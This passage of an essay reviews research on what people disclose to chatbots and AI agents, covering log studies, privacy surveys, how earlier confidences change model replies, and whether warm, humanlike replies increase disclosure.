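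*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whose users had agreed to share them in return for free access. These users might have been more careful because they knew strangers could read their chats, but the service may also have attracted people who didn't want OpenAI to know what they were doing, such as writing erotic stories. More than 70% of the conversations contained something that privacy software flags, usually the name of a person or organisation, though many of the people were probably fictional. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that such software misses, such as sexual preferences or drug use, including one person's question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk.

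More recent studies use complete ChatGPT histories, which people download and donate. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) collected them in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Karnam and colleagues collected theirs in the United States and four European countries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) measured only health information, and some of its conversations came from the four countries Zaman and Garimella studied.

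| Study | Material | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 conversations | Conversations on a sensitive subject that privacy software misses | Almost 15% |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million messages | Messages with personal information | 34.5% |
| Karnam and colleagues | 825,000 exchanges | Exchanges with personal data | 22% |
| Karnam and colleagues | 138,000 conversations | Conversations with personal data | 35% |
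| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | 179,057 conversations | Conversations with personal health information | 21.3% |

The two teams defined personal information differently, and both used a language model to find it, so the gap between 34.5% of messages and 22% of exchanges doesn't show that people in one set of countries confide more. When Karnam and colleagues checked a sample by hand, the model's labels for personal data were correct 79% of the time.

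Most of what people reveal is fairly ordinary. In Zaman and Garimella's data, a quarter of the messages with personal information were about work or education, and another 19% were about lifestyle and habits. Mood, personality and state of mind made up 11.6%, physical health 3.9% and mental health 1.4%. Of all messages, about one in 25 revealed mood, personality or state of mind, and about one in 75 revealed physical health. Few people state their age or gender outright, except in health questions. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the most common health disclosures were details such as age, gender and occupation, which people gave as context for a question, as the person with the wine did.

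In Zaman and Garimella's data, the first half of a person's history contained 52.2% of their disclosures on average. That share would be much higher if people disclosed more while the assistant was new to them, and much lower if they disclosed more as their trust grew. The nearly even split looks more like the result of a steady supply of problems to solve. People do go on disclosing, as the permanence prediction says, but perhaps only because they go on needing help. These counts don't measure intimacy, though, so the disclosures could have become more private without becoming more frequent.

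### The company that stores the text

Patients know roughly who reads a nurse's notes, but it is less clear who will read a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI receives it, and Zaman and Garimella point out that such logs also reach researchers, public datasets, courts and advertising systems.

CASA researchers have long claimed that people respond to the machine itself rather than to its maker. Sundar and Nass tested this in 2000 by telling some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer. The two groups responded differently, which suggests that computer users aren't always thinking of the programmer. But a programmer who finished work years ago is easier to forget than a company that keeps the transcript. Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that logs can't show whether users think they are addressing the chatbot, the company or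 the researchers collecting the data.

Surveys suggest that people know there is a company behind the chatbot but seldom think about it. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. When the researchers suggested that a developer's staff might read users' chats, 91% thought it possible, but only 40% had come across the idea before. Only 7% had opted out of letting companies train models on their chats, and 27% had removed sensitive details from what they typed.

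When people do think about the company behind an assistant, they withhold different things than they would from another person. Malki and colleagues asked how willing people would be to share twelve kinds of information if it was relevant to their task. About 66% were not at all willing to share contact details, compared with 21% for health information and 14% for sexual orientation. Most people would give a new acquaintance their phone number long before discussing their medical history. The order is nearly reversed with a chatbot, which makes sense if people worry about fraud or identification rather than what the listener thinks of them.

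The American results are similar. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 chatbot users, mostly young and well educated, recruited through social media and personal contacts. On average, people were uncomfortable sharing personal information (2.18 on a five-point scale). Nearly 95% were hesitant to share a credit card number, 83% a phone number, and only 19% their sexual orientation.

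Of the Americans, 70% were hesitant to share medical information, while 21% of the British refused outright. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because hesitation is milder than refusal. British respondents were also told to assume that the information would help with their task, while the American survey listed kinds of information without mentioning a task. This may explain some of the difference, because a medical history is much easier to share when it helps answer a question.

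*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a conflict between the privacy users say they want and what they disclose, but the conflict may be smaller than it sounds. The 277 chatbot users in *PrivacySIM* (2026) said they often share details about their work and education, and rarely share passwords, criminal records, religion or political views. The pattern is much the same in Zaman and Garimella's logs, so people seem to describe their habits fairly accurately. Account credentials appeared in under 2% of the logged messages with personal information, but that still amounts to about 8,000 messages.

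The company's role counts against equality, since people withhold things from a chatbot that they would tell almost anyone and share things they would keep from a stranger. Concealment still holds, but people hide things from a different audience. Reciprocity and the gradient are unaffected, and may even explain why people who know about the company forget it while typing.

### Replies that depend on earlier confidences

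The early experiments used lines the researchers had written in advance. A large language model composes each reply from the whole conversation so far, so an early confession can change how it responds to small talk later. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, October 2026) tested this. The researchers had one model play invented people with worries about work, family or friends. These characters made remarks at four depths, from public facts to emotional vulnerability, in an order the researchers had fixed. Four other models replied.

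The researchers then gave each model matched remarks after different conversation histories. In one comparison, some conversations had built up gradually to the deepest level, while others had been at that level from the start. Of 832 comparisons, 119 (14%) showed a significant difference in the reply. The most common difference was whether the model accepted the user's account of themselves or questioned it. When a user talked about focusing on work and climbing, one model praised this as a sensible way to manage energy. After a conversation that had been deeply personal throughout, the same model called it a "shield" against what the user was really feeling.

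Many of these effects persisted after the conversation returned to everyday matters. At the end of a deep stretch, conversations differed in 38 ways from those that had stayed shallow. Four turns later, 30 of these differences were still detectable, typically at 58% of their original size. In one case, a user who had earlier described panic attacks mentioned needing to find the marking guide for a project, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol told them what to do "if searching starts another panic attack".

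The user's own disclosures partly determine how personal the machine becomes, which is a problem for the gradient prediction because it treats social cues as a property that a designer gives a machine. Permanence also becomes harder to test, because after a month of use two people may have assistants that behave quite differently. Reciprocity is still plausible and could now run in both directions, with the person and the machine each responding to the other's disclosures. Kwok and colleagues can't say whether it does, because their users were simulated. They suggest testing whether the machine's replies affect what real people disclose next.

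### Information that nobody typed

Some assistants act as agents, carrying out tasks themselves, often with access to a person's email, calendar or files. Suppose someone connects one to their mailbox and asks it to find a free afternoon for a dentist appointment. The request discloses only the appointment, but to carry it out the assistant might read a wine merchant's receipts, a letter from a clinic and a message from a sister about their father's drinking.

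The emails that users pasted in Zhang and colleagues' sample contained details unrelated to what the users wanted. In the interviews, the effort of sharing material sometimes protected privacy. One woman pasted only parts of her résumé into ChatGPT because she was too lazy to select the whole thing. Another uploaded original research data to Claude because it made adding documents easy. When an agent has access to a user's folder, the user no longer has to select or upload each file.

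A model can also infer personal details from ordinary messages. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which people explicitly described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to guess their age, gender and country from the rest. It did well on country and fairly well on gender, but it misidentified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical questions with men. It also didn't place anyone aged 45 or over in the right age group. So a company could hold personal information that people never gave it, and some of it would be wrong.

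All five predictions are about what people choose to tell a machine. Agents don't refute the predictions, but they make them less useful for estimating how much information a machine has about someone. The equality prediction could hold for everything a person types, and the agent would still have more information about them than any friend. Concealment would fail in practice when, for example, a person writes "a glass or two" but their receipts show a bottle a night. The agent also has information about the sister, who never chose to tell it anything.

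Choosing whether to grant an agent access is still a disclosure decision, and social cues may affect it. Researchers could test this by varying how friendly the agent is and recording which folders people let it open.

### Warm replies

All of this may underestimate the Media Equation, because a large language model produces far more social cues than the black-and-white text that Reeves and Nass used. In *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, Petrasch and Jucks (2026) argue that CASA should still apply to chatbots because they are new and their cues are richer. They had 327 German-speaking students watch recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice mode. In one, a chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria is open. She finds it closed and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The participants expected the chatbot to recognise the sarcasm, although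 only they and the student knew the cafeteria was closed. People also make this mistake with each other. But the participants only watched the conversations and disclosed nothing themselves.

A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had told ChatGPT about fears that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend". A man whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed told ChatGPT about his dead brother when it prompted him, and said of it, "He wanted to know everything." In Karnam and colleagues' data, people included personal data in over 35% of exchanges in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18 to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. Companion exchanges made up 35% of voice exchanges and 14% of those in other modes.

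But companion exchanges made up only 14% of the total, so by these figures they account for about a quarter of the exchanges with personal data. The other three-quarters come from people who wanted advice or help with a task. People looking for company also have to talk about themselves to get what they want, so even the companion exchanges don't show that warmth caused the disclosure.

The change over time is harder to interpret. From mid-2024, the share of ChatGPT's messages that presented it as humanlike, for example by expressing feelings, rose from about 30% to about 60%. Users' own humanlike treatment of it, such as saying "please" or chatting casually, stayed between 20 and 30%, though under a simple gradient it should have risen too. Personal data did become more common, as the gradient predicts, but people were also asking more about their health, and 51% of health conversations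 contained personal data. That shift in subject could explain the increase without any change in how people felt about the machine.

ChatGPT also steered conversations more. The share of longer conversations in which users took up at least one of its suggestions or requests for information rose from about 11% to almost 50%. If assistants increasingly ask the questions, the old experiments become more relevant again.

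To tell whether people disclose because the assistant is warm or because they want a better answer, researchers could look for details the task doesn't require. In the question about sleeping tablets, the person's age and the bottle a night affect the answer, but the father's drinking and the shame do not. If people disclose to get a better answer, they should give only the relevant details, however the assistant sounds. If warmth makes them confide, they should give more irrelevant details as the replies become warmer.

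An experiment could randomly assign people with real medical questions to a warm or a neutral version of the same model, with the same advice and number of follow-up questions. Doctors who don't know which version each person used would mark the details that could have changed the advice. The researchers would need to exclude pasted text, because people include irrelevant details there to save effort. Researchers could get a rougher answer sooner from existing logs by comparing what people revealed in questions on the same subject before and after ChatGPT's replies became more humanlike in mid-2024.
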